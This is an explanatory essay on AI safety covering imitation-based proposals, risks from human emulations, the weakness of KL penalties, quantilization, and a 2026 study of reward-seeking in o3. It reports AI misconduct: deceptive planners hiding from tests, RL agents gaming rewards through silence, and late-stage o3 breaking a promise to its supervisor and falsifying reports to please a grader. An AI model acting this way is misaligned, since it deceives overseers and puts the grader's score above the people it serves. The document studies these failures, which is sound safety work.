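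Average accuracy wouldn't reveal a planner that acted rarely. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.7, its loss on that word rises by about 6.6 nats. If it does this once in a million words, its average loss rises by less than 0.00001 nats per word, which would be very hard to notice. A deceptive planner might also make no deliberate errors during a test. Behavioural tests of base models can therefore find some kinds of inner planner but can't rule out deceptive alignment.

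Researchers could test Cohen and Hutter's claim about gradient updates more directly by building a small network in which a planner approves or rejects an accurate imitator's output, and training the network so that the planner always approves. They could then continue ordinary imitation training and regularly check whether the planner could still pursue its original goal. Repeating this with shared parameters and different amounts of weight decay would show how quickly the planner disappears and in which networks it survives.

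## Would imitations of people stay safe if they were fast, numerous and powerful?

Even a perfectly faithful imitation, with no planner hidden inside it, would only be as safe as the person it copies, and how dangerous people are depends a lot on their circumstances. A copy of the shop's employee that answers letters about kettles is in much the same position as the employee. But no person has ever policed the world, as the copies in Cohen's plan would.

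### Guards or researchers

Cohen's figure of seven billion imitations to watch people, one per person, was a rough estimate. In the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, he said that monitoring would probably need more imitations than any other part of keeping order, and that one imitation could realistically watch ten people. That would reduce the number to 700 million. His lower guess of a thousand makes sense only if most people don't need watching, perhaps because few organizations own enough computers to train dangerous AI.

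The careful team could start with a few copies and use their earnings to pay for more. Growing from ten copies to 700 million takes about 26 doublings, or a little over two years if the number doubles every month. Cohen had no opinion about how fast the number would double in practice.

Dai asked what copies with ordinary human skills could do against other people's defences, and worried that the attempt might start a war that the careful team might lose. Cohen guessed that a few dozen people could work out the details in a year. Dai was sceptical, but no more so than about other safety proposals, and thought this one might be worth pursuing alongside them.

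Krueger's suggestion of imitating AI safety researchers wouldn't require anyone to police the world. The dialogue *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* discusses the similar plan of "uploading" such researchers (making whole brain emulations of them) and running the emulations faster. Part of the appeal is that a copy of a human might be easier to trust than a language model doing the same research.

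Suppose $N$ copies run at $s$ times human speed, and a human researcher would spend a fraction $w$ of the time waiting for experiments that nobody can speed up. In one calendar year, the copies do

$$\frac{N}{w + (1-w)/s}$$

researcher-years of work. Here are some examples:

| Copies | Speed | Researcher-years with no waiting | Researcher-years with 20% waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 times human | 10,000 | about 3,600 |
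| 1,000 | 100 times human | 100,000 | about 4,800 |
| 10,000 | 10 times human | 100,000 | about 36,000 |

A thousand copies at 100 times human speed need roughly as much computing power as ten thousand copies at 10 times human speed. If experiments take up a fifth of the work, having more copies is much better than having faster ones. Speed is more valuable in mathematics and other theory, where there are few experiments to wait for and a long line of thought may be hard to divide among copies. Wyeth's hope of doing safety research a hundred times faster is therefore more realistic for theory than for experiments.

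The researchers would need less power than the guards. But other people would build the next AI on the researchers' conclusions, so flaws in the researchers' values or judgement could still do lasting harm.

### Situations nobody has been in

A faithful copy of a person would have that person's weaknesses. Issawiki's *Human safety problem* explains that people can behave badly in situations their experience hasn't prepared them for, just as a cleaning robot that learned its job in a factory may be dangerous in an office. Dai calls such weaknesses human safety problems, and thinks people probably behave sensibly in only a limited range of situations. They might gain new powers faster than their moral ideas can adapt, or meet an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

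Several people in the 2019 discussion worried about imitations gaining power. A commenter called shminux argued that people are fairly harmless while they have little power over others, and expected a group of powerful imitations to become a clique hostile to real humans. Issawiki quotes a similar comment that people are friendly largely because they need to cooperate with others about as powerful as themselves. If so, an imitation could become unfriendly as it gained power, even if the copy was accurate and nobody manipulated it.

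This is a serious objection, but neither commenter offers much evidence for it. Parents have enormous power over small children, and most treat them well. Dictators are a biased sample, because most fought hard for power, whereas Cohen could choose households that never wanted it. Still, nobody knows how an ordinary household would behave after a year of watching over the world, and recordings of the household at home wouldn't show it.

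High speed would also isolate the copies. At 100 times human speed, an hour's meeting with an ordinary person would seem to last four days. At 10,000 times, a one-minute wait for a reply would feel like a week. Wyeth accepts that a copy running that much faster than everything around it would eventually go insane, though he thinks any competent plan would avoid this. One commenter pointed out that a copy can't get a hug, and Cohen answered that this was why his system would imitate a whole household. Dai has similarly suggested keeping emulations together in a familiar, supportive virtual environment. Either arrangement would give the copies company, but they would still be isolated from people living at normal speed.

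The copies might also realize that they are copies. Dai expected those that managed other copies to suspect it, and another commenter thought they might panic. Cohen agreed that an accurate imitation would become suspicious if the real people would after seeing the same things. But he didn't think that well-adjusted people would end up killing everyone, however strange their experiences became. He suggested looking at what the real household does when the system hands it a decision, especially whether its members wonder if they are real or try to take over.

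That test is reasonable for ambition but poor for an imitation's discovery that it is a copy. If a message tells a member of the household that they are a copy, they can see that it is false by getting up from the keyboard. The recordings therefore contain only people who had good reason to ignore such messages, and an exact imitation of them would ignore the messages too, even though they were now true. This might keep it calm, but it would be acting on a mistake about its own situation. A brain emulation would probably work out the truth and then react as its original would to the same news, but there are no recordings of anyone learning that they really are a copy.

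### Who controls the copies

Cohen thought that real people could stay in charge of seven billion imitations, because someone in a position of power can keep human-level minds in check. The operators decide what each copy sees and which copies can communicate, and they have a record of everything the copies do. They can also reward copies with very little effort. For example, while recording a household, the team might send it a message announcing a treat and then deliver a good dinner. The imitation would later respond to that message as the household did, without anyone having to provide a real dinner.

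Cohen called this combination "a dictator's dream". He argued that copies would have to be very unlike people to organize a rebellion against their own interests, and that even if they ended up in charge, they would pursue their goals lazily and with common sense, as people do. He thought managing them would be more like governing a very large population than controlling an alien machine, and he took history as evidence that governing people is a solvable problem.

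Dai doubted that anyone had found a very robust solution. He also objected that running such a system could corrupt the real people in charge of it. Better control makes this problem worse, because the copies would obey a corrupt operator too. A human dictator depends on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, but copies are much less likely to refuse an operator who controls everything they know.

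A commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* had a similar concern. They argued that modern democracies are stable partly because their citizens could overthrow the government, and that since emulations on private servers couldn't do this, governments would gradually stop protecting them. Wyeth replied that nobody can predict an emulation society in such detail, and that people would put a huge amount of work into planning for one if uploading became practical.

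Cohen also saw a moral problem. He thought that if the copies had experiences and felt imprisoned, the arrangement would already be close to an existential catastrophe. He hoped the team could avoid this by designing the training data carefully. He was generally unsure about consciousness.

### Copying one person who agrees to it

In Wyeth's plan, each copy would imitate one person and would ideally want what that person wants, so the plan doesn't begin with a ruler and a population. He starts from a thought experiment in which someone scans his brain and runs a faster copy. Wyeth wouldn't exploit the copy and doesn't think it would plot against him, because both would still want to protect his family and prevent human extinction.

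Wyeth is confident that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original, a claim he calls "weak upload sufficiency". If such an emulation became the most powerful being in the world, it would guard its original and wouldn't want any successor to kill her. "Strong upload sufficiency" is the claim that an emulation can be almost perfectly aligned with its original, even serving the wishes she had before the upload instead of its own. Wyeth thinks this is roughly true of some people but not all. He accepts that torture could turn almost any emulation against its original.

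Weak upload sufficiency gives little assurance to anyone but the person copied, because a copy that cares about its original might still be ruthless towards other people. One commenter described meeting a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on others, and considered a perfect copy of such a person an existential risk. Wyeth would therefore copy more than ten people once the technology was well tested, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that decent copies could band together against ruthless ones.

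If 1% of candidates are dangerous and nobody can tell which, copying ten people carries about a 10% chance of including at least one dangerous person, and copying a thousand makes it almost certain. The plan has to rely on the other copies to restrain the dangerous ones. That could work while the copies have similar power, which is also when people tend to behave best, but it could fail if one copy became much more powerful than the rest.

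Values may also drift over time. An emulation made once would gradually diverge from its original, and at 100 times human speed it would live through a century while the original aged by a year. Wyeth thinks the emulation would have to keep studying the original just to keep understanding her goals. He suspects that strong upload sufficiency usually decays into the weak kind, or sometimes into something worse.

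A commenter said that his own values had changed in ten years at normal speed, and that he could imagine becoming, after a few centuries, someone he would now find horrifying. Wyeth answered that people usually endorse how their values change. The commenter made the good point that the person endorsing the changes already has the new values. Approval from the original person would be more reassuring, but she would have only one day to review every hundred days of the copy's life.

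Dai feared that emulations might do terrible things with the resources of whole galaxies. He found uploading carefully selected people somewhat acceptable but much scarier than his preferred plan of a long pause in AI development, partly because "power corrupts". Wyeth proposed choosing the first people for their philosophical ability. Dai replied that they would be unrepresentative, with far too many atheists, for example, so many people would oppose the plan. Wyeth acknowledged that humanity's record isn't great, since societies with laws against animal cruelty also have factory farms. He thought emulations might be easier to watch than people, but that there could be far more of them to harm.

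Wyeth also admits that pure imitation sacrifices a lot of capability. If the disadvantage were a constant factor, such as needing ten times as much computing power for the same work, people might accept it because they would trust their own copies more than a commercial model. But he guesses that the gap would grow, because brains are inefficient and can't quickly improve themselves. If a rival system's efficiency doubled every year while the copy's stayed the same, a tenfold disadvantage would become 320-fold in five years.

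The copies would then need either a pause in developing more dangerous AI or a way to become smarter without changing what they want. Wyeth thinks they could safely write ordinary software tools, but that these wouldn't close the gap. He also suggests running a copy for only twenty seconds at a time to predict which steps in a person's reasoning the person would soon regret. This is much less ambitious, but it would leave the copy almost no time to drift.

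Some people are trying to get part of the benefit from language models. *Guardian Angels* (2026) proposes personal models that try to emulate a user's values to amplify the user rather than replace them. Wyeth's reply to a commenter with a similar project also applies here. He doubted that fine-tuning a large existing model would produce an emulation that generalizes properly, and he thought prompting one would be worse.

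### Emulated brains

Whole brain emulation could avoid having to learn a person from their behaviour, so it is a good test of what might go wrong with faithful copies. In 2008 Anders Sandberg, who studies the ethics of emulation, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a roadmap suggesting that it might be feasible by mid-century.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes a way to prevent drift. The operators save an emulation's state and test copies of it in staged situations while observing the software directly. When they find a version with trustworthy motives, they make as many copies as they need, let each one work for a short time, then delete it and start a fresh one. A government could staff its army and police this way, with perhaps one copy for every other resident, much as in Cohen's estimate. It could use them to enforce a ban on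 dangerous weapons or a liberal constitution, or to set up a permanent totalitarian state.

Resetting a copy to an earlier state erases whatever it has learned, which prevents its values from drifting. This suits guards better than researchers, because someone working on a difficult theory needs months or years of learning. Shulman would save a new state after the copy has learned what its job requires, but this would also save any change in its values.

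Identical copies would also share their faults. If 1% of a million human police officers are disloyal, the other 990,000 can still oppose them. But if all million officers are copies of a single saved emulation that has a 1% chance of being secretly disloyal, there is a 1% chance that all of them are disloyal. Someone who found an argument that persuaded one copy could also use it on all the others, and a copy that had just been reset wouldn't remember the last attempt.

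Competition could change the population of emulations even if no individual copy changed. In one of Shulman's examples, an employer saves a worker at their most alert, copies them for each short task and deletes the copy afterwards. This might multiply output several times over on jobs that take less than an hour. In an unregulated market, wages would fall towards the cost of running an emulation, and emulations who objected to deletion might no longer be able to afford the computers they ran on. The survivors would mostly belong to "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members willingly die for the group.

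Such groups might be dangerous in a war. Suppose a country could destroy its rival by attacking first, but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. That prospect deters ordinary people, but a superorganism might regard the losses as routine deletions, because it could use the spoils of war to build new computers and quickly replace its members.

Bostrom has warned that emulations with objectionable values might take over the world, and that unrestrained competition among emulations might remove happiness, humour and even conscious experience from the future. Shulman argues that superorganisms make a takeover more likely but could also control this competition, because they make it easier to form a single world authority. Cohen's guards involve the same trade-off.

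Shulman suggests that rival countries send joint inspection teams containing copies loyal to each side, to avoid relying on one group. Regular resets would stop the inspectors from taking home military secrets. Joint teams partly answer Dai's worry about corrupt operators, because no single operator would control every inspector, but they wouldn't protect people if the leaders all wanted the same bad thing. Shulman also recommends choosing and testing the earliest emulations for benevolence, before competition has much time to act on them.

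Any of these plans could fail if someone stole a copy. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that publishing emulation technology openly would make it safer if people can secure the computers that run it, but might make it more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively favour openness. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg has pointed out that thieves could illegally copy digital minds, and that emulations could be edited or instantly erased. He has asked whether an emulation should have a right to run in real time so that it can take part in ordinary society. This would also limit the isolation that comes with running faster.

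It may be hard to settle what people owe emulations before anyone builds them. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) regards the moral status of emulated animals as uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy. Treating human copies well also matters for safety. Wyeth thinks a copy forced to work constantly without reward might try to escape and take back the life it remembers.

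## Does keeping a goal-directed AI close to an imitative one make it safe?

Pure imitation gives up a lot of capability, so developers may want to start with an imitator and add some reinforcement learning (RL). A common precaution is to penalize the model for departing from the imitator it started as. The model can then earn more reward than a person would, but it loses points for doing things a person would rarely do. Cohen, who had proposed building imitators first, later helped show that this precaution is weaker than it looks.

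### The penalty

When the reward comes from a second model that predicts people's preferences, a model trained only to raise its score may exploit the scorer's errors. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is why such training typically includes a penalty. With $\pi_0$ for the base model and $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty, training tries to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

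where $x$ is the request and $y$ the reply. The trained model comes first in the KL divergence, so doing something that the base model would never do carries an infinite penalty. The best possible policy, which *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives in this form, is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) has a short proof. The quantity being maximized equals $\beta \ln Z$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, and that divergence is zero only when the two are the same. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the formula as an update of beliefs, with the base model as the starting opinion and the reward as the evidence.

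Suppose the shop's employees never promise that a refund will arrive within the hour, but a base model trained on their letters gives this promise a probability of 1%. The reward is the customer's rating, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reply | Reward | Base model | $\beta$ = 1 | $\beta$ = 0.1 | $\beta$ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0.6 | 70% | 71.6% | 51.8% | 2.3% |
| Replacement | 0.5 | 29% | 26.8% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
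| False promise | 1.0 | 1% | 1.5% | 40.4% | 97.6% |

For $\beta$ = 0.1, the three weights are 0.70 × e⁶ ≈ 282, 0.29 × e⁵ ≈ 43 and 0.01 × e¹⁰ ≈ 220, and dividing each by their total gives the percentages. A strong penalty leaves the base model almost unchanged, but the false promise becomes the most likely outcome when the penalty is weak.

If the base model had given the false promise a probability of exactly zero, that probability would have stayed at zero for every $\beta$. This property is the penalty's main appeal for safety, and other measures of distance can lack it. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025), Cohen and colleagues consider a limit on total variation distance, which is roughly how much probability moves from some actions to others. They prove that under such a limit, only actions that maximize expected reward become more likely, even if the base model perfectly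 imitates a trusted person.

### Close to the imitator but far from the person

The problem in the shop example arises because the base model gives 1% probability to a promise no employee would make. The policy for $\beta$ = 0.1 is about 1.2 nats from the base model but infinitely far from the employees. Training an imitator keeps the person's behaviour close to the imitator's predictions, and the penalty keeps the agent close to the imitator, but together they do not limit how far the agent can be from the person.

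A better imitator would give the false promise less probability, but the main theorem of Cohen and colleagues shows that more human data helps surprisingly little when the imitator is an ideal Bayesian one, a version of Solomonoff induction.

As in Kosoy's argument, each extra bit of description halves a candidate's starting weight. One program might behave like an honest employee. A second might behave identically until some event first happens, such as the arrival of the millionth complaint, and then do whatever earns the most reward. If describing the event, the reward and a planning procedure takes $\Delta$ extra bits, the second program starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first.

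Until the millionth complaint arrives, the two programs make identical predictions, so the records can't favour either of them. Every other candidate has a similar twin. When the event happens, at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's total weight is therefore on seeking reward. An agent that starts seeking reward at that point has a divergence from the imitator of at most

$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi) + d \;\text{ bits}$$

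where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that describes something, $U$ is the goal, $E$ is the event and $d$ is a constant. The remaining term tells the planner when its plan is good enough: $v$ is a target that can be as close as desired to the highest achievable value, and $\xi$ is the probability that the imitator gave to everything that has happened so far. The limit covers the agent's entire remaining life, and it applies even if the people in the records would never have behaved this way.

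An agent can behave strangely forever and still incur only a limited penalty for departing from the base model. Suppose the base model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the pattern "every reply from now on is blank", and otherwise predicts ordinary conversation, in which one reply in ten is blank. The agent starts sending only blank replies. The first three add 2.3, 2.2 and 1.7 nats to the penalty. By then the base model assigns the pattern a probability of about one half, because blank replies are evidence for it. The fifth blank adds less than 0.1 nats, and all the later ones together add about 0.01. The total can never exceed ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, however long the pattern continues.

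With $\beta$ = 0.1, this would reduce the agent's reward by 0.69 points. If silence earned an extra 0.01 points per reply, the agent would make up the loss after 69 replies and come out ahead from then on. An agent with a fixed limit on its total divergence can also copy the base model, which adds no divergence, until a suitable event occurs, and then diverge by the full amount.

More human data affects this limit mainly by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. Once the records include a millionth complaint, the agent has to wait for a different unprecedented event. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

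The theorem shows that a policy of this kind exists within a certain budget, but not that training would find it. It doesn't give the size of $\Delta$ for any real system. If $\Delta$ were 500 bits, the policy might need about 347 nats, and a budget of 20 nats could exclude it. A reward model with billions of parameters takes many bits to describe, although an agent that receives its reward as an input needs only a short instruction to add up those inputs. Cohen and colleagues also assume that near-maximal reward is dangerous, for example because an agent could secure it only by taking control of the process that sets its reward. Real language models don't perform Solomonoff induction, so it matters whether they behave similarly.

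### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested this with Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, an RL agent wrote the teacher's lines and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a small program called DistilBERT rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each episode ended after 256 tokens.

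They first tried a fixed penalty per token, as companies do, but couldn't find a good setting. Once the agent discovered a high-reward strategy, the penalty became too small to matter, and a penalty large enough to stop this prevented the agent from learning at all. They therefore designed a network that couldn't exceed a set limit on divergence from Mixtral over the whole episode. They trained four agents with a limit of 10 nats and discarded one because it had learned much less than the other three. They trained three more agents with a limit of 20 nats.

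The agents learned to say nothing, because a silent teacher tends to get silence in return, and an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5. These exchanges are short, so many fit into one episode. The agents with 20 nats used much of their budget early to establish the silence, and maintaining it then used very little. They also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. The agents with 10 nats couldn't make every reply empty, but they used nearly all their budget trying and had moderate success.

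GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The percentages show how often it chose the first of the two:

| Comparison | "Better" | "More complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

A budget of 10 nats allows an agent to do consistently what the base model does about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep saying nothing to a student who had just written "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agents stayed within 10 nats of the imitator but moved more than 10 nats away from the people whose text it had learned from.

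They also doubled the length of the conversations without changing the budgets, so the average divergence per token fell. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with a budget of 20. Developers who watch only the per-token average could therefore miss a large change in behaviour.

This is good evidence that an RL agent can, with little penalty, push a base model into a simple pattern that people wouldn't follow. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the theorem. Silence is simple, but not because it maximizes reward, and Cohen and colleagues say they haven't confirmed that the highest-scoring behaviour is usually simple. An agent that acts as a rude teacher is also very different from one that seizes control of its reward.

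### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the penalty but replacing the imitator with the 2022 design, which asks a human when it is unsure. This imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of its candidate policies assigns, so it never gives an action more probability than the human would, provided that the human's true policy is still a candidate. The agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the human, so an agent that stays within 10 nats of the imitator also stays within 10 nats of the human. If the human would never do something, the agent can't do it under any finite limit on divergence.

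They describe the change as going from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". An ordinary Bayesian imitator leaves some probability on whatever it can't rule out, while the cautious one withholds probability from anything that even one plausible candidate rules out.

This caution leaves some probability unassigned, which goes to asking for help. In the earlier example with an honest and a rash candidate, the probability of asking an employee was 20%. An agent that never asked would be at least ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, from the imitator on every such complaint, and would use up a 20-nat budget in about 90 complaints. The agent therefore has to be able to ask for help too. If the candidates disagreed so much that every other action had zero probability, asking would be the only thing the agent could do.

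Nobody knows how to compute this for something as large as a language model, because ordinary training produces one network, not a list of candidates. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several networks might be used in place of the candidates, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the important possibilities. Networks trained on the same text might all make the same mistake. If each assigned the blank-reply pattern a probability of 1 in 1,000, the lowest probability would still be 1 in 1,000.

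### Unusual ways to reach ordinary goals

One commenter objected that people can often judge a result even when they couldn't say how they would act themselves. A person can reward a program for winning at chess, or an AI for curing malaria, even if it makes no sense to imagine that person taking some of the steps. If so, rewards can generalize further than imitation, and keeping an AI close to human behaviour works only until someone wants it to do what people can't. Another participant replied that anyone who can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate from normal behaviour too.

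I think the objection is right about capability. A KL penalty may even discourage the wrong kind of unusual behavior, because it is low for a strange pattern that is easy to predict once it has started, but high for original work that remains improbable under the base model at each step. If a brilliant plan has ten steps, and the base model assigns each a probability of 1 in 100 given the previous steps, the penalty for the plan is about 46 nats. The penalty for permanent silence was less than 7.

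This doesn't make the reward trustworthy, though. Developers added the penalty because their rewards had errors. For example, a reward for curing malaria might leave out much about how to treat the patients. Cohen and colleagues accept that avoiding radically inhuman behaviour could limit what a superhuman intelligence can do, but they expect their method to allow "decently-superhuman" performance.

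### Choosing at random from the better options

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different compromise called quantilization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer that takes the actions a person might choose, weighted by how likely the person is to choose them, and ranks them by expected reward. It picks at random from the top fraction, such as the best 10%. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random choice is very likely to be fine, whereas a search for the most extreme apple might find the rotten one.

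If $D(a)$ is the probability that the person chooses action $a$ and $q$ is the fraction kept, the quantilizer's probability $Q_q(a)$ satisfies

$$Q_q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore makes no action more than ten times as likely as the person does, so its expected harm is at most ten times the person's. In the shop example, the base model makes the false promise 1% of the time. Because that reply has the highest reward, all of its probability falls in the top tenth that the quantilizer samples from. The quantilizer would therefore make the false promise 10% of the time, compared with 40% under the penalty with $\beta$ = 0.1.

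A quantilizer's bound applies to each action separately, whereas a KL budget limits only an average. A 0.1-quantilizer's KL divergence from its base distribution is at most ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. An agent with a KL budget of 2.3 nats could raise the probability of an event from 0.1% to about 43%, while the quantilizer could raise it only to 1%.

Developers can approximate quantilization by having a model write $N$ answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. No answer becomes more than $N$ times as likely as it was under the original model. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* gives the KL divergence from the original model as at most $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, which is about 1.8 nats for 16 answers.

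The protection weakens if the quantilizer chooses again at every step. Five successive choices from the top 10% could make a particular sequence 10⁵ times as likely as it would be from a person. Choosing a whole plan at once avoids this, but finding a plan in the top 0.1% may require generating about a thousand. The bound also depends on the base distribution. If that comes from an imitator that overestimates how likely a person is to do something terrible, the quantilizer can multiply the error by up to $1/q$.

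*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee on overall results also requires a limit on how good an action's unmeasured effects can be. Suppose a few of a person's actions do enormous unmeasured good and a few do enormous unmeasured harm, and these cancel out on average. A quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and discard the good ones. Carey proves that if neither the good nor the harm has a limit, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

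Carey also tried quantilizers in three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. One task rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the RL agent leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers beat the RL agents in all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the robot task, when they copied the best 1% of demonstrations. They did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car up a hill and at video pinball, although pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

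Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that such limits on how strongly a system optimizes probably wouldn't improve safety enough to justify the significant loss in performance, because they would restrict the system's planning everywhere, including where strong planning is harmless.

### How strongly developers use the penalty

In 2025 Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models were RL agents that a KL penalty kept close to a purely predictive base policy. This was too general even then, because the model that the penalty keeps the agent close to is often one that developers have already trained on example replies, and by 2025 some developers were leaving the penalty out.

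*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a penalty weight of 0.001. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula above would multiply the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1000}$, so the penalty would hardly restrain the model at the optimum. This is only a rough guide, because the training algorithm, GRPO, rescales rewards and training stops well before the optimum. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training. Its R1-Zero model trained for 10,400 steps, so this happened about 25 times. After the first replacement, the penalty no longer measured the distance from the original imitator.

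Later in the year, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported that different kinds of task benefited from different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty or none could give better results in mathematics. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists four papers from 2025 that improved performance without any penalty. In a small test in *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing the penalty from GRPO changed a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 53.4% to 54.0%. But *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, from November 2026, cites evidence that a carefully designed penalty improves both reasoning and training stability.

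Even a developer who includes the penalty may not implement it as the formula specifies. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found in *A Comedy of Estimators* that the usual version of GRPO adds an estimate of the divergence in a way that biases training, so it doesn't optimize the intended objective. Another common estimate, added in the same place, has no effect on average. Models trained without this bias did better both on the mathematics they had practised and on unrelated science questions.

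Developers who want to preserve a base model's abilities can also mix RL with further training to predict text, instead of using a KL penalty. None of the KL penalties tested in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) matched this mixture at improving mathematics while retaining other knowledge. The comparison measured abilities, so it doesn't show whether the mixture would keep an agent's behaviour any closer to a person's.

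We can't infer from these settings what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use for their best models. In the published work, developers mostly set the penalty to improve performance and keep training stable, and they weaken or remove it when it interferes with those goals. A budget strict enough to address the problem Cohen and colleagues describe would have to cover the model's whole period of operation, and would probably reduce performance much more than these developers have been willing to accept.

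## What do experiments show when reinforcement learning follows imitation?

Developers often use a weak KL penalty or none, so experiments are needed to find out how much of a base model's human-like behaviour remains after reinforcement learning (RL). Watching the trained model doesn't always show why it behaves as it does. Suppose two of the shop's employees never make false promises, one because she is honest and the other because the manager reads every letter. Their letters will look the same until the manager stops reading them. Similarly, a model that seems honest after RL may have kept a habit it learned from human writing, or it may have learned that its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, rewards honesty.

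### Following the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell these apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, define "reward-seeking" as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it expects the grader to reward.

Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by doing something the developers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives examples of each without the other. A simple game-playing program that spins a boat in circles for points hacks its reward but has no concept of a grader. A language model that could cheat on a test, but holds back because a grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking even though it behaves as intended.

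Capable models may recognize a test if the prompt simply tells them that the grader wants one thing and the users want another. When the researchers tried this on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in at least one case the model worked out that it was being tested and sided with the users. They therefore taught the model the conflicting preferences by training it further on about 9,200 invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one set, OpenAI's grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set and then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks.

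Let $R_1$ be the share of programs with single quotation marks when the grader prefers them, and $R_2$ the share when the leadership does. The measure of reward-seeking is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

which is positive if the model sides with the grader and negative if it sides with the leadership.

The documents describe only what each party prefers, not how AI models behave, because a model could otherwise have imitated any AI it read about. The two parties also have to disagree. In early trials with only one party's preferences, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style required by a fictional EU law because it inferred that the leadership would support the law.

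Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader in three of the four sets of tests.

They then applied it to four versions of o3, which OpenAI had saved at different points in a single RL run. The run trained only capabilities and included no safety training, so these weren't the o3 that customers used. As the run went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader against the users, the leadership and the fictional law. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, which counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that later versions were just better at absorbing documents. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but weaker and less consistent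 on longer programming exercises.

Nobody is harmed by the wrong quotation marks, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping the promise and completing its programming task. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
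|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one attempt, the late version recalled that the leadership treated any broken promise as a failure. It reasoned that the grader's tests would fail if it stopped there, so it made the promise and broke it. The researchers found a similar pattern in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator.

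In these results, o3's honesty came to depend more on the grader during RL. The late version could be very honest, but mainly when it had learned that honesty would score well. The results don't show that RL made o3 a liar. Before it saw any of the documents, the late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time, and the early version broke its promise much more often than the 40% in the table. The documents probably made both versions think more about honesty.

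The study also can't show how much of a human disposition was lost, because it has no human comparison and the earliest version had already been through some RL. Plenty of employees would break a minor promise to finish a job, especially if their boss rewarded it.

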